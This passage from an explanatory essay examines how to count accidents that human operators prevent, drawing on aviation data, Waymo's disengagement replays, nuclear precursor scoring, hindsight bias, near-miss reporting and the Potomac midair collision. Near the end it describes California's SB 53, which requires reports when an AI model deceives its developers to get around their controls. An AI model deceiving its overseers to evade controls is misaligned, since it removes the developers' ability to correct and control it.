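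That lower limit is the difference between the two accident rates, so anyone who has both rates has a minimum number of saves. Airlines have only the rate with pilots. Flights on which nobody intervened are a poor substitute for the missing rate, because pilots intervene when something looks wrong and the other flights were probably safer to begin with. The comparison could make interventions look useless or even harmful, a problem epidemiologists call confounding.

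Knowing how the machine works can make up for some of the missing data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of how causes connect can narrow the limits on the probability that one event caused another. When judging whether an operator prevented an accident, it is most useful to know what else would have stopped it.

### When another safeguard would have worked

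Suppose an autopilot begins a descent too early and a pilot levels off. If he hadn't, an accident would have followed only if the other pilot missed the error, the controller missed it too, and the ground-proximity alarm came too late. If the chances of those failures were 20%, 50% and 2%, the probability of necessity would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.002, or one in 500.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Safeguards that share a weakness fail together, which makes the probability higher than the product. On Lion Air flight 043, a single faulty sensor set off the stall warning, disturbed the speed display and made MCAS push the nose down.

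In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues describe a study by NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Airline pilots in a Boeing 737-800 simulator faced a large leak in one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems, which use fluid under pressure to move its parts. The leaking system, A, helps to drive the flight controls, but system B is a physical backup that can drive all of them alone with no loss of control. The pilots could have ignored the leak and still steered, though with some risk, because a pump left running without fluid can burn out its motor or start a fire.

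System A also lowers the landing gear, so the crews had to lower it by hand. Otherwise the aircraft would have landed on its belly, and the damage would probably have made the landing an accident under ICAO's rules. So within one event, some of the pilots' actions had a low probability of necessity, while lowering the gear had a probability close to 1. A tally that records the event as a single "managed malfunction" doesn't show this difference.

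The landing gear also shows that "without the operator" can mean two things. Nobody would lower the gear if the pilot were removed from today's 737, but engineers designing a 737 to fly without pilots would add a motor to lower it. The probability of necessity for the existing aircraft measures how much pilots matter in that aircraft, but it overstates how much they would matter in a redesigned one.

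The probability of necessity can mislead when two safeguards would each have been enough. If a pilot and an automatic system would both have prevented a collision, neither was necessary, and a manager could use that to justify removing either one, even though removing both would allow the collision. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, divide responsibility for harm among robots and software agents that work together. When two commands were each sufficient to cause the harm, their method gives each a responsibility of one half. Applied to a rescue, it would give the pilot and the automatic system one half each, which better describes who was protecting the aircraft. The probability of necessity is still the right figure for predicting what happens if one safeguard is removed and the other stays.

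### Waymo's replays

Engineers who have the machine's software can rerun it from the moment the operator took over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained safety driver at the wheel, and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. Each time a safety driver had switched off the self-driving system (a disengagement), the researchers estimated whether the car would have touched anything if it had carried on.

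1. They restart the software with the car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, together with what its sensors recorded. They use the version that was in the car that day, because engineers had improved later versions using these very events.
2. They compare the car's simulated path with the recorded positions of other road users. If the paths never overlap, they count no contact.
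3. If the paths do overlap, they model how the other person would have reacted. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who is only standing near a crossing, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so his recorded path runs into the simulated, slower Waymo. In reality he would have seen it slowing. The engineers therefore replace his recorded path with a model that brakes or swerves after a realistic delay, calibrated on real collisions and near-collisions.
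4. If contact remains, they grade its severity from what the car hit or what hit it, the speed and the angle.

The result was 47 contacts, real and simulated.

| Severity | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag fired, or would have, in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

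The safety drivers prevented 27 of the 29 simulated contacts. In the other two cases a collision happened despite the takeover, but the simulation showed a somewhat worse one without it, so Schwall and colleagues counted the worse version. *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, a commentary on the results, says that 62% of the events (29 of 47) did not actually happen. The correct figure is 57% (27 of 47).

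Neither percentage measures the share of potential accidents that safety drivers prevent, because in 14 of the 18 real contacts another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, usually at low speed, and a safety driver could have done little about it. One of those Waymos had no safety driver.

Whether the 27 count as saves depends on what counts as an accident. More than half of the simulated contacts were too gentle to hurt anyone, and in two of them a pedestrian or cyclist touched a car that had already stopped. Under a definition like the one for aircraft, which requires serious injury or major damage, few if any of the 27 would qualify. At most five would have set off an airbag. In one of these, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver would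 not have reacted, because his driving suggested he was badly impaired or exhausted. If he would have swerved at the last moment, the takeover did not prevent an accident.

The simulation found no contact after more than 99.9% of disengagements. But Waymo counted every occasion on which someone or something switched the system off, and only a tiny fraction had to do with safety, so this figure doesn't show that takeovers rarely prevent accidents. If 29 contacts are less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles.

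California used to require companies to report a narrower set of disengagements, those relevant to safety. According to *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, Waymo improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in these filings. At one every 11,000 miles, the Phoenix cars would have had about 550 such events, and 29 contacts would be about 5% of them. The 5% is only a rough guide because the comparison mixes different roads and years. Still, the choice of which takeovers to count could change the share of saves about fiftyfold. Even 5% would mean that most safety takeovers were unnecessary, as expected when drivers are trained to disengage whenever they feel uncomfortable.

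### What the replays leave out

Waymo built the models, ran them and published the results. Because the models of human reactions are proprietary, Schwall and colleagues only outline them, so outsiders cannot check whether a slightly slower cyclist or a more distracted driver would have changed the count.

Each modelled road user has only one response to a given situation, whereas real people vary in how fast they react and whether they are looking. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some takeovers scored as harmless might have prevented a collision. The second error could matter more because so many takeovers were scored as harmless. Suppose each of 29,000 takeovers without a simulated contact had a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in contact, perhaps because the driver behind was looking at a phone. Together they would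 add 29 expected contacts, doubling the simulated total.

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, avoid this by simulating the same scenario many times with random variation. Each scenario then has a collision probability between 0 and 1. They developed the method for a United Nations rule on automated lane-keeping, which forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" and judges preventability against a skilled and attentive driver. Applied to takeovers, repeated simulation would estimate the probability of necessity directly. Schwall and colleagues mention a probabilistic version as a possible improvement, at the price of more complexity.

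The simulations also cover only a few seconds, which helps with accuracy because a person's reaction to an emergency is easier to predict than the next minute of traffic. But they leave out dangers that develop slowly, as well as second impacts. Schwall and colleagues estimate that second impacts matter little, since in 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles in similar conditions, no later impact was worse than the first.

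Scanlon and colleagues (2021) used simulation in the opposite direction, putting Waymo's software into reconstructions of real fatal crashes. They warn that simulating each crash only once, from police reports alone, may give variable results. Disengagement replays start from better data because the car recorded what happened up to the takeover.

### From 48.8 million flights to saves

Holbrook's ratio of 157,000 interventions per accident is based on 48.8 million accident-free flights with a malfunction. Applying Waymo's figure of under 0.1% to those flights gives a rough idea of how much the ratio would shrink if it counted only saves. Pilots would have made fewer than 48,800 saves, or fewer than about 157 for each of the 310 accidents involving human error.

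| Share of the 48.8 million that were saves | Saves in ten years | Saves per accident involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48.8 million | 157,000 |
| 1% | 488,000 | 1,570 |
| 0.1% | 48,800 | 157 |
| 0.01% | 4,880 | 16 |
| 0.001% | 488 | 1.6 |

The table shows how much depends on a share that nobody has measured, and there is no good reason to think that the share for cars applies to aircraft. Two differences suggest that it is higher for aircraft. A safety driver can disengage the system for a reason unrelated to safety, while the cockpit observers counted flights with a fault that mattered to the crew. Waymo's software also keeps driving if the safety driver does nothing, whereas in the simulated hydraulic leak the engaged autopilot disconnected if it relied on system A, and the pilot had to fly by hand or engage the other autopilot.

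Other differences suggest a lower share. An airliner at cruising altitude usually has minutes to spare, a second pilot and duplicate systems, whereas a car may be a second from a collision. Waymo also counted touches at walking pace, while the 388 accidents in Holbrook's table involved deaths or serious damage. Without data, the combined effect of these differences can't be estimated, so the true share could be above or below 0.1%.

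The figures at the top of the table can be roughly checked. If 1% of the flights with malfunctions were saves, pilots would prevent an accident on one flight in 500, and an airline with 500 flights a day would avoid one every day by handling malfunctions alone. That seems far too many. At 0.1%, it would avoid one every ten days, which still seems high for modern jets but is harder to rule out.

Holbrook drew a more careful conclusion from the same table in an earlier presentation, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). He said that people who look only at errors and failures "ignore the vast majority of human impacts on the system". The 48.8 million figure can support that statement, because a person can have an impact on the system without having prevented an accident.

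### Scoring by the safeguards that remained

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission measures how close an event came to disaster without first deciding who prevented it. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which dates from 1979, reviews the event reports that nuclear power stations must file. Analysts use a risk model of the plant, which lists the combinations of failures that would damage the reactor core, and mark the equipment that broke as failed. Everything else keeps its usual chance of failing, including the pumps that started and the operators who did the right thing. The score is the resulting probability of core damage. An event that scores at least one in a million is a precursor, and one that scores at least one in a thousand is a significant precursor. When analysts applied the method to events from the 1970s, the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse was among the significant precursors.

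Suppose a pipe leaks, operators fail to isolate such a leak one time in 100, and the automatic pumps behind them fail one time in 1,000. The event scores 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which makes it a precursor. To get the operators' probability of necessity, the analysts would have to mark the operators' action as failed and run the model again, which leaves only the pumps and gives one in 1,000. A regulator can use the score to judge how dangerous the event was with operators in place, and the second figure to judge how much the operators contributed.

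The method has an advantage over judging what nearly happened, because a safe ending does not lower the score. ICAO's test for serious incidents, based on how many defences remained, is a cruder version of the same idea that uses categories instead of probabilities.

Its main weakness is that the score is only as accurate as the model. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails to start from thousands of tests, but they rely largely on expert judgement to estimate the chance that a tired crew misreads a gauge. Risk models have also traditionally handled forgotten actions better than wrong ones, such as cutting back the emergency cooling, as operators did at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. Faults that no designer foresaw are missing from the model.

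### Taking the operator out in a simulator

Another approach is to give several crews the same emergency and vary who is there to handle it. Of the 18 runs with the hydraulic leak, six had two pilots, six had a single pilot, and six had a first officer whose captain was resting and could not return until two minutes after the alarm. All 18 landed safely, so a count of accidents would show no benefit from the second pilot.

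Other results were less reassuring. When one pilot was absent at the start, crews took about three times as long to begin the correct checklist. One lone captain chose the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. A lone first officer let the aircraft descend for almost ten minutes and 12,000 feet while he worked through checklists, until he read that the second autopilot was available. Either lapse could have been dangerous with more traffic or higher ground nearby.

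Twelve safe landings with a pilot missing or delayed are also weak evidence. Even if the accident rate in those conditions were 20%, there would be about a 7% chance of no accidents in 12 runs. The pilots knew the purpose of the experiment beforehand and flew six kinds of emergency over two days, so they were probably more alert than a crew on an ordinary night flight.

NASA's researchers, whose wider study Flight Safety Foundation described in 2018, concluded that the data supported "the criticality of the human's role" in recovering from failures. The pilots did deal with the failures, but every run had at least one pilot, so the experiment could compare crews of two with single pilots but couldn't show what would have happened without any. A replay like Waymo's would start from a real flight's recorded data and simulate the aircraft continuing without the crew's correction. This is straightforward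 if the autopilot was flying. If it had disconnected, the engineers would have to decide what an aircraft with nobody at the controls would do, and that assumption alone might determine the result.

### Judges who know how it ended

For many events nobody has a model or a replay, and the only option is to ask experts whether the operator prevented an accident. A study sponsored by the FAA took this kind of approach to accidents that could have been much worse without the crew's actions. Experts can consider details that no model includes, such as a controller's tone of voice, but they usually know how the event ended, and that affects their judgement.

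The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, known as hindsight bias, in 1975. His volunteers read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those not told the result gave a British victory 34% on average. Those told that the British had won, and asked how likely that had been beforehand, gave it 57%. The bias appeared for the other outcomes too, whether or not the reported outcome was true. Most people did not notice it in themselves. When Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they had not known the result, they still overestimated what they would have known.

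When an operator prevents an accident, hindsight bias can work in either direction. Experts who read that a flight landed normally will probably think it was always going to, and so underrate the pilot's action. If the file is headed "crew averts collision", they may see the collision as having been almost certain. The same intervention could therefore get a low or a high probability of necessity depending on the wording of the summary. After an accident, the bias works against operators, because a danger that looks obvious afterwards makes the person who missed it look careless. *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter in the textbook *Behind Human Error*, notes that repeated verdicts of human error have built confidence in the idea that people are the problem.

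Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found a related effect, outcome bias, in 1988. They described decisions to students and asked how good the thinking behind them had been. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Some students read that the operation had succeeded, and others read that the patient had died. Students rated the same decision higher when it turned out well, although they had all the information the doctor had. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not count. When the decisions were gambles, students also rated a choice higher if they learned that the alternative would have turned out badly.

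This last result applies to replays. Reviewers who see a simulation end in a crash will probably praise the safety driver's takeover, and those who see the software brake in time may call the same takeover needless, even though the driver knew the same things in both cases. Whether a takeover prevented a crash is a separate question from whether it was a good decision. A company that rewarded drivers only for preventing crashes would teach them to wait until a crash was almost certain. Holbrook and colleagues found the same confusion in aviation's lists of pilot behaviour, which tend to treat an action as good when the result was good.

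Professional experience does not remove the bias. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases. The researchers had altered some of the cases so that a temporary injury became permanent, or the reverse. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury became permanent.

A panel can reduce these effects by reading the record only up to the moment the operator acted and estimating the chance of an accident if nobody had done anything. Fischhoff's results suggest that telling experts to ignore the ending would not be enough. The organisers could also mix in events that engineers have already replayed. If the panel's estimates average 30% for takeovers that ended in contact in only 5% of replays, it is probably overestimating the other cases too.

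## How much near-miss reporting captures

Every method for judging whether an operator prevented an accident needs a list of events. Accident files leave out prevented accidents, so the list has to come from voluntary near-miss reports and from machines that record events whether or not anyone noticed them. If these two sources together caught almost everything, analysts could fill in the missing cases and count prevented accidents alongside failures.

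### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known reporting scheme began on 15 April 1976, about sixteen months after TWA flight 514 hit the ridge near Dulles. The FAA had started its own scheme in May 1975 but soon turned to NASA, which neither enforces flight rules nor investigates accidents. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists four design principles, which are that reporting is voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and run by an independent body. Anyone with a safety concern can send a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes.

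NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency processes reports. Two analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics read each report within five working days and sort it. If it describes a hazard that somebody could remove, they alert whoever is responsible, without naming the reporter. In 2023, for instance, they sent an alert that two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and the FAA replied that it would correct them. NASA cannot order a correction. The analysts pick some reports for closer study, and may telephone the reporter to clear up details. They then remove everything that could identify anyone, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. The anonymous version goes into a public database.

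Pilots also get limited immunity in return for reporting. If a pilot has broken a rule, the FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

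This arrangement encourages people to report their own mistakes, and van der Schaaf and Kanse found such reports very rare at the chemical plant. It does much less to encourage reports of saves. A pilot who spots a faulty display and works around it without breaking any rule needs no immunity, and one who knowingly departs from procedure to head off trouble, before an emergency justifies it, does not meet the first condition for it. The FAA acknowledges that some people report to reduce their own culpability, though it believes this is becoming less common.

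### Why the counts are not rates

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days, and has received over 2.3 million in all. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which 4,695 came from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 266 from controllers. Most reports no longer come to NASA directly. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the federal budget office, NASA expects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines that run their own schemes. The total can therefore rise because another airline connects its computers to NASA's.

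The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = events × share that somebody notices × share of those that somebody reports

The number of reports a scheme receives depends on both how many dangerous events occur and what share of them people report, so it cannot by itself give the rate of dangerous events. In 2020 NASA received 65,656 reports, 39% fewer than in 2019, but the pandemic had grounded much of the traffic, so the fall does not show that flying became 39% safer per flight. Smaller changes are harder to explain. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from a business-aviation safety foundation, shows reports to its scheme falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests better flying, the end of winter weather and a loss of interest in reporting as possible causes. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) concluded that its data could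 direct attention to where risk is concentrated but could not measure how much the risk had changed.

The reports may also be inaccurate. NASA does not verify them, and when the FAA compares pilots' estimates with the flight recorder, it finds that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. For these reasons the FAA advises against using the database to work out distributions or trends, but recommends it for finding hazards.

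About 45,000 flights a day use American airspace, according to Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, so the 10,000 reports NASA receives each month amount to about one for every 135 flights. Cockpit observers recorded a malfunction on one airline flight in five. If that rate held for all flights, crews would meet a malfunction on roughly 270,000 flights a month, and fewer than 4% of those flights would have produced a report, even if every report were about a malfunction. Most of the malfunctions were probably too minor to be worth reporting, so this does not mean that pilots hide 96% of the dangerous ones. But nobody could work out Holbrook's 48.8 million interventions, or the share of them that were saves, from the database.

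### Which events people report

A small sample would be enough if it were representative. Operators at the Dutch chemical plant would have reported 9% of the mistakes they recorded in their diaries, but with only 33 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%.

Van der Schaaf and Kanse also compared the events' consequences. At most five of the 33 diary events had any lasting consequence, all minor: three delays, one loss of production or quality, and one repair. Of the 50 events they had sampled from the plant's official scheme, 20 had led to minor repair costs, and in 14 the hazard had remained for a significant time before anyone removed it. Since the operators had judged both groups equally dangerous, the official scheme seems to have been more likely to miss events from which operators had recovered completely, a milder form of the accident record's problem.

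Part of this difference may come from the kinds of events recorded. The diaries covered only operators' own errors, while the events in the official reports involved several failures at once, and van der Schaaf and Kanse suggest that people may find their own errors easier to correct fully. But hospital research they cite found a similar pattern. Lawton and Parker found in 2002 that health workers were more likely to report an event when a patient had come to harm, and that near misses were likely to go unreported.

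Other events are missing because nobody noticed them. John Downer, reviewing Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* for LSE, gives the example of a controller who almost confuses two aircraft's call signs and never learns how close the mistake came to causing a disaster. Promising immunity will not get such an event reported. Like pilot surveys, reporting schemes are therefore biased towards what operators noticed. Better reporting could add saves faster than harmless mistakes, which would make operators look better than they are.

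### What flight recorders add

Flight Operational Quality Assurance programmes search flight recorder data for anything outside set limits, so airlines can find events without relying on anyone to notice, remember or report them. Because an airline knows how many flights it has searched, it can also calculate how often these events occur.

The most useful work of this sort for measuring saves comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs the FAA's research centre. McCollum, in *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety*, describes how its researchers searched five years of data covering 30 million flights for stalls and cases where two aircraft came too close. The search left 16,000 flight records, about one flight in 1,900. For each, the researchers measured how long the crew spent on every step of the recovery, whether the crew followed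 the procedure, and how much time there was before an accident would have happened. They used these measurements to estimate the probability that a crew would run out of time or make a mistake.

This measure is close to a catch rate for two specific dangers, and it is based on what crews did in real emergencies. McCollum gives no results, so it is impossible to say how high the rate is. The method also counts only cases after the aircraft has stalled or come too close to another. A crew that noticed the speed falling and added power a minute earlier would not be among the 16,000. Written reports are still better for learning the crew's reasons.

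### Close calls near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), brings together several records of earlier close encounters near the airport. People made some of these records and machines made others, so comparing them offers a rare chance to see how much reporting captures.

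| Record | Period | Average per month | Pilots' reports as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline schemes of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 | |
| Radar: helicopter within 500 feet of an aeroplane | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 | 27% |
| Radar: within 1,000 feet | 2018 to 2025 | 65.6 | 2% |
| Automatic risk system: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet in height | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 | 0.4% |

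The 1,000-foot figure comes from *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the head of the board's safety data group. The shares are rough because the periods differ, other schemes held more reports (some perhaps of the same events), and the pilots may have reported encounters that were not among the closest. Still, the share of near misses that were reported ranges from about a quarter to one in 260, depending on how close an encounter must be to count, and the FAA had no standard definition.

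Most of the 390 encounters a month were probably not near misses. Controllers near the airport often relied on visual separation, in which a pilot confirms seeing the other aircraft and agrees to keep clear of it. Passing within a mile is normal under that procedure, and as the NTSB points out, pilots who apply it successfully have nothing to report. But some of the encounters must have ended safely only because a pilot looked up in time, and others only because the aircraft happened to be at different heights. The position data cannot separate these cases, so the total of 15,214 encounters without a collision could be read as thousands of successful interventions by pilots or as thousands of warnings.

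One reason for the low number of reports was that the reporting rule depended on the collision avoidance system. PSA Airlines, which flew the jet, required its pilots to report any instruction from the system to climb or descend. The system does not give these instructions below 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms. Pilots therefore had nothing they were required to report in the last stage of the approach, where the helicopter route passed closest. The system still gives a less urgent alert at that height, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not store it in the data their airlines collected. The jet's crew received that alert about 20 seconds before the collision, and they had been trained not to manoeuvre on it alone.

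The evidence on file was enough to show the danger, but nobody acted on it. The Army's system showed no near misses in the area. Defence policy required the Army to have a programme for reviewing its helicopters' flight data for safety, but nobody had funded one, so it had none. According to Price, 49% of helicopters on the route under the approach path had exceeded its height limits at least once. PSA saw its pilots' reports and recorder data but not the radar data. The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly all the evidence but had not used the radar data to count close encounters. Its officials admitted at a hearing that they had missed the signs.

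Some warnings were more than ten years old. A near miss between an airliner and a military helicopter in May 2013 led to a working group at the airport's control tower, whose proposals about the route were not adopted. A helicopter at the permitted 200 feet over the river's eastern bank would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to one of the runways, and closer if it strayed further over the water. The NTSB included the FAA's placement of the route in its statement of probable cause, along with the agency's failure to review the available data or act on recommendations.

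FlightGlobal (2025) reported that in March 2025 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the 15,214 encounters came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time". The final report attributes the matching monthly average to an automatic system that measures the distance between aircraft. Voluntary reporting would never have produced that number, so the collision is better evidence for automatic recording than for voluntary reports. It also shows that neither prevents accidents unless someone has the job of reviewing the records.

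### Which near misses airlines learn from

The study of 64 American airlines by Madsen and his colleagues suggests that such neglect follows a pattern. The airlines' safety performance improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. After near misses, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*, it improved only if the event fitted a recognised category and the industry already knew that this category had caused accidents. Fire on board and ice on the wings met both conditions.

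*Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* lists two types of problem, faults in cockpit displays and nuisance warnings or false alarms, among the categories that airlines overlooked. Lion Air flight 043 had both. If airlines learn from a near miss only when something like it has already caused a crash, a new kind of fault will keep looking harmless as long as operators catch it.

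The study covers only what airlines did with recorded near misses, so an airline that failed to record more of them would also appear to have less to learn from. The researchers also attribute near misses to "good fortune", whereas van der Schaaf and Kanse credit a timely recovery. The label affects how a manager responds, because someone who sees luck will look for the fault, while someone who sees skill may congratulate the crew without investigating further.

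Madsen and his colleagues studied ground radar data from four airports. In one month no aircraft collided while taxiing, but two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta and six times at Minneapolis. The researchers ask whether Atlanta is more dangerous or its pilots and controllers are more skilful at working close together. The published summary says that such events were 31% more frequent at Atlanta, but the counts it prints give a slightly lower rate there, 8.3 per 100,000 encounters against 9.3. Even a correct rate would not show which explanation is right.

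Southwest flight 1455 landed steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, in March 2000, went through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. Similar approaches had worked before, so until that day anyone judging by results could have counted them as good flying.

### Recording what crews do well

Several groups are trying to record good performance directly instead of waiting for reports of trouble. Some airlines have trained observers to note what crews do well, and others interview pilots. Billman and colleagues developed their survey because they consider both methods too expensive to use on a large scale.

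In the Aviation Week article, Barry Butler, president of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, describes a joint project with NASA. Researchers record crews in a simulator as they deal with heavy traffic, shifting winds and diversions around weather. The pilots then watch the video and explain what they were doing. The researchers use speech recognition and language software to find moments when a crew anticipated a problem or planned for it. They choose the problems beforehand and see the crews that fail to cope as well as those that succeed, which no reporting scheme can do. The method's weakness is that the pilots know they are in a simulator.

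The same team is building a language model to search accident reports for good performance. This may reveal how crews limited the damage, but few of these reports can describe a save of the whole flight, because every flight ended in an accident. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a 2025 NASA presentation, instead applies language models to the reports people send to NASA, which are more likely to describe true saves. There are over two million of them, so reading them by machine is a sensible use of existing records, though it cannot recover events that nobody reported.

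American Airlines and Southwest Airlines both have teams that collect data on positive performance. Butler writes that the directors of these programmes "say they have seen results", but he gives no figures. Without a measure such as Continental's 70% drop in approaches outside the limits, it is hard to tell whether the programmes have made flying safer or mainly changed how pilots feel about safety staff. Even that change could be useful, because pilots may report more if they expect safety staff to be interested.

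### California stops counting disengagements

Regulators can also require companies to report interventions, as California did for years with disengagements of self-driving cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped that requirement in April 2026. Companies must now report a takeover only when a test driver responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the self-driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

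California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". They included precautionary and routine takeovers, which companies had argued were a burden to report. The department wants data on actual failures rather than on how cautious a company's drivers are. Waymo's replays support this argument, since the simulated car hardly ever touched anything after a disengagement. A published count also gives companies a reason to discourage takeovers, which a regulator should not want. The counts were never comparable, either. The department says the old rule applied whenever the system was switched off, but Waymo's filings included only a small fraction of its disengagements.

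The case against the change is that a bad count can still point to good cases. Three kinds of save may now go unreported:

- The system works as designed, but the design is wrong for the situation. If the software takes a cyclist for a shadow, no part has broken, and the company decides whether to call the mistake a malfunction.
- Another road user creates the danger. The wrong-way driver in Waymo's Phoenix data is an example, because the Waymo had not failed.
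- The driver acts before the failure shows. A takeover has to respond to a failure to be reportable, so the most alert drivers will leave the fewest records.

The department will still receive regular operating data and a description of each company's safety case, its argument that the cars are safe enough. It can also demand information about particular incidents on public roads, but only if it knows they happened, and it is least likely to know when the driver handled the incident well.

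The regulator could have asked for something between the old rule and the new one. Companies that can simulate what would have happened without a takeover could report every case in which the simulated car hits something, whatever the cause. Waymo would have reported 29 events for its 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, few enough for an official to read each one. The regulator would have to trust the company's simulation or pay someone to check it, and smaller companies might struggle to build one. But the reports would cover the takeovers most likely to have prevented a collision, which neither rule singles out.

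### Incident rules for artificial intelligence

Newer laws on artificial intelligence mostly require reports of harm that has happened. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a "serious incident", defined as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a hospital's software recommends a lethal dose and a nurse refuses to give it, none of these harms has occurred. The EU's earlier regulation on medical devices, from 2017, has a wider definition that includes incidents that might have led to death or grave harm, so the same near miss would probably have to be reported if the software also qualified as a medical device.

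California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. Most of the definition also depends on harm, such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. But developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They must report this even if an employee catches the model before anyone is hurt. If an employee stops a dangerous action that involved no deception, the law generally requires no report.

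The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after sale. A conscientious provider may therefore have a record of the nurse's refusal, as United had of its crew's narrow escape near Dulles, but it would have no duty to share that record with others who use the same software.

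## How missing saves distort the share of accidents blamed on humans

Accident records include the accidents that operators start but not the ones they prevent. So the better operators are at catching faults, the larger the share of recorded accidents that investigators blame on them.

### How better operators raise the percentage

Let m be the number of dangerous faults that a machine develops over some period, c the catch rate and e the number of accidents that operators start. The record then holds e + m(1 − c) accidents and leaves out the mc saves, so

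human-error share = e / (e + m(1 − c))

The table shows how the share of accidents blamed on humans changes with the catch rate when the machine has 1,000 dangerous faults and operators start 80 accidents.

| Catch rate | Faults missed | Recorded accidents | Human-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,080 | 7% |
| 50% | 500 | 580 | 14% |
| 90% | 100 | 180 | 44% |
| 98% | 20 | 100 | 80% |
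| 99.5% | 5 | 85 | 94% |

Accidents fall by more than 90% from the top row to the bottom row, entirely because operators catch more faults. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the operators had become much worse.

More reliable machines also raise the share of accidents blamed on humans. If operators catch 90% of faults and the machine's faults drop from 1,000 to 100, the share rises from 44% to 89%, even though the operators are no better or worse than before. This probably explains part of aviation's history. Early aircraft broke down often enough to cause many accidents without any pilot error, and as engines and airframes improved, pilots' mistakes caused a larger share of the remaining accidents.

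### Two systems with the same record

Two very different systems can produce the same accident record.

| | Fault-prone machine | Reliable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous faults (m) | 1,000 | 50 |
| Catch rate (c) | 98% | 60% |
| Accidents operators start (e) | 80 | 80 |
| Faults operators miss | 20 | 20 |
| Recorded accidents | 100 | 100 |
| Human-error share | 80% | 80% |
| Saves | 980 | 30 |
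| Accidents if nobody were there | 1,000 | 50 |

A regulator comparing the two files would see 100 accidents in each, 80 of them due to human error. But removing the operators would increase accidents tenfold on the fault-prone machine and halve them on the reliable one.

As in the comparison of accident rates, operators reduce the total only if they prevent more accidents than they start:

mc > e

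On the fault-prone machine 980 is far more than 80, and on the reliable one 30 is less than 80.

The same condition can be written with the human-error share, H. If N is the number of recorded accidents, then e is HN and the missed faults, m(1 − c), are (1 − H)N. Substituting these into mc > e gives

c(1 − H) > H(1 − c), which simplifies to c > H

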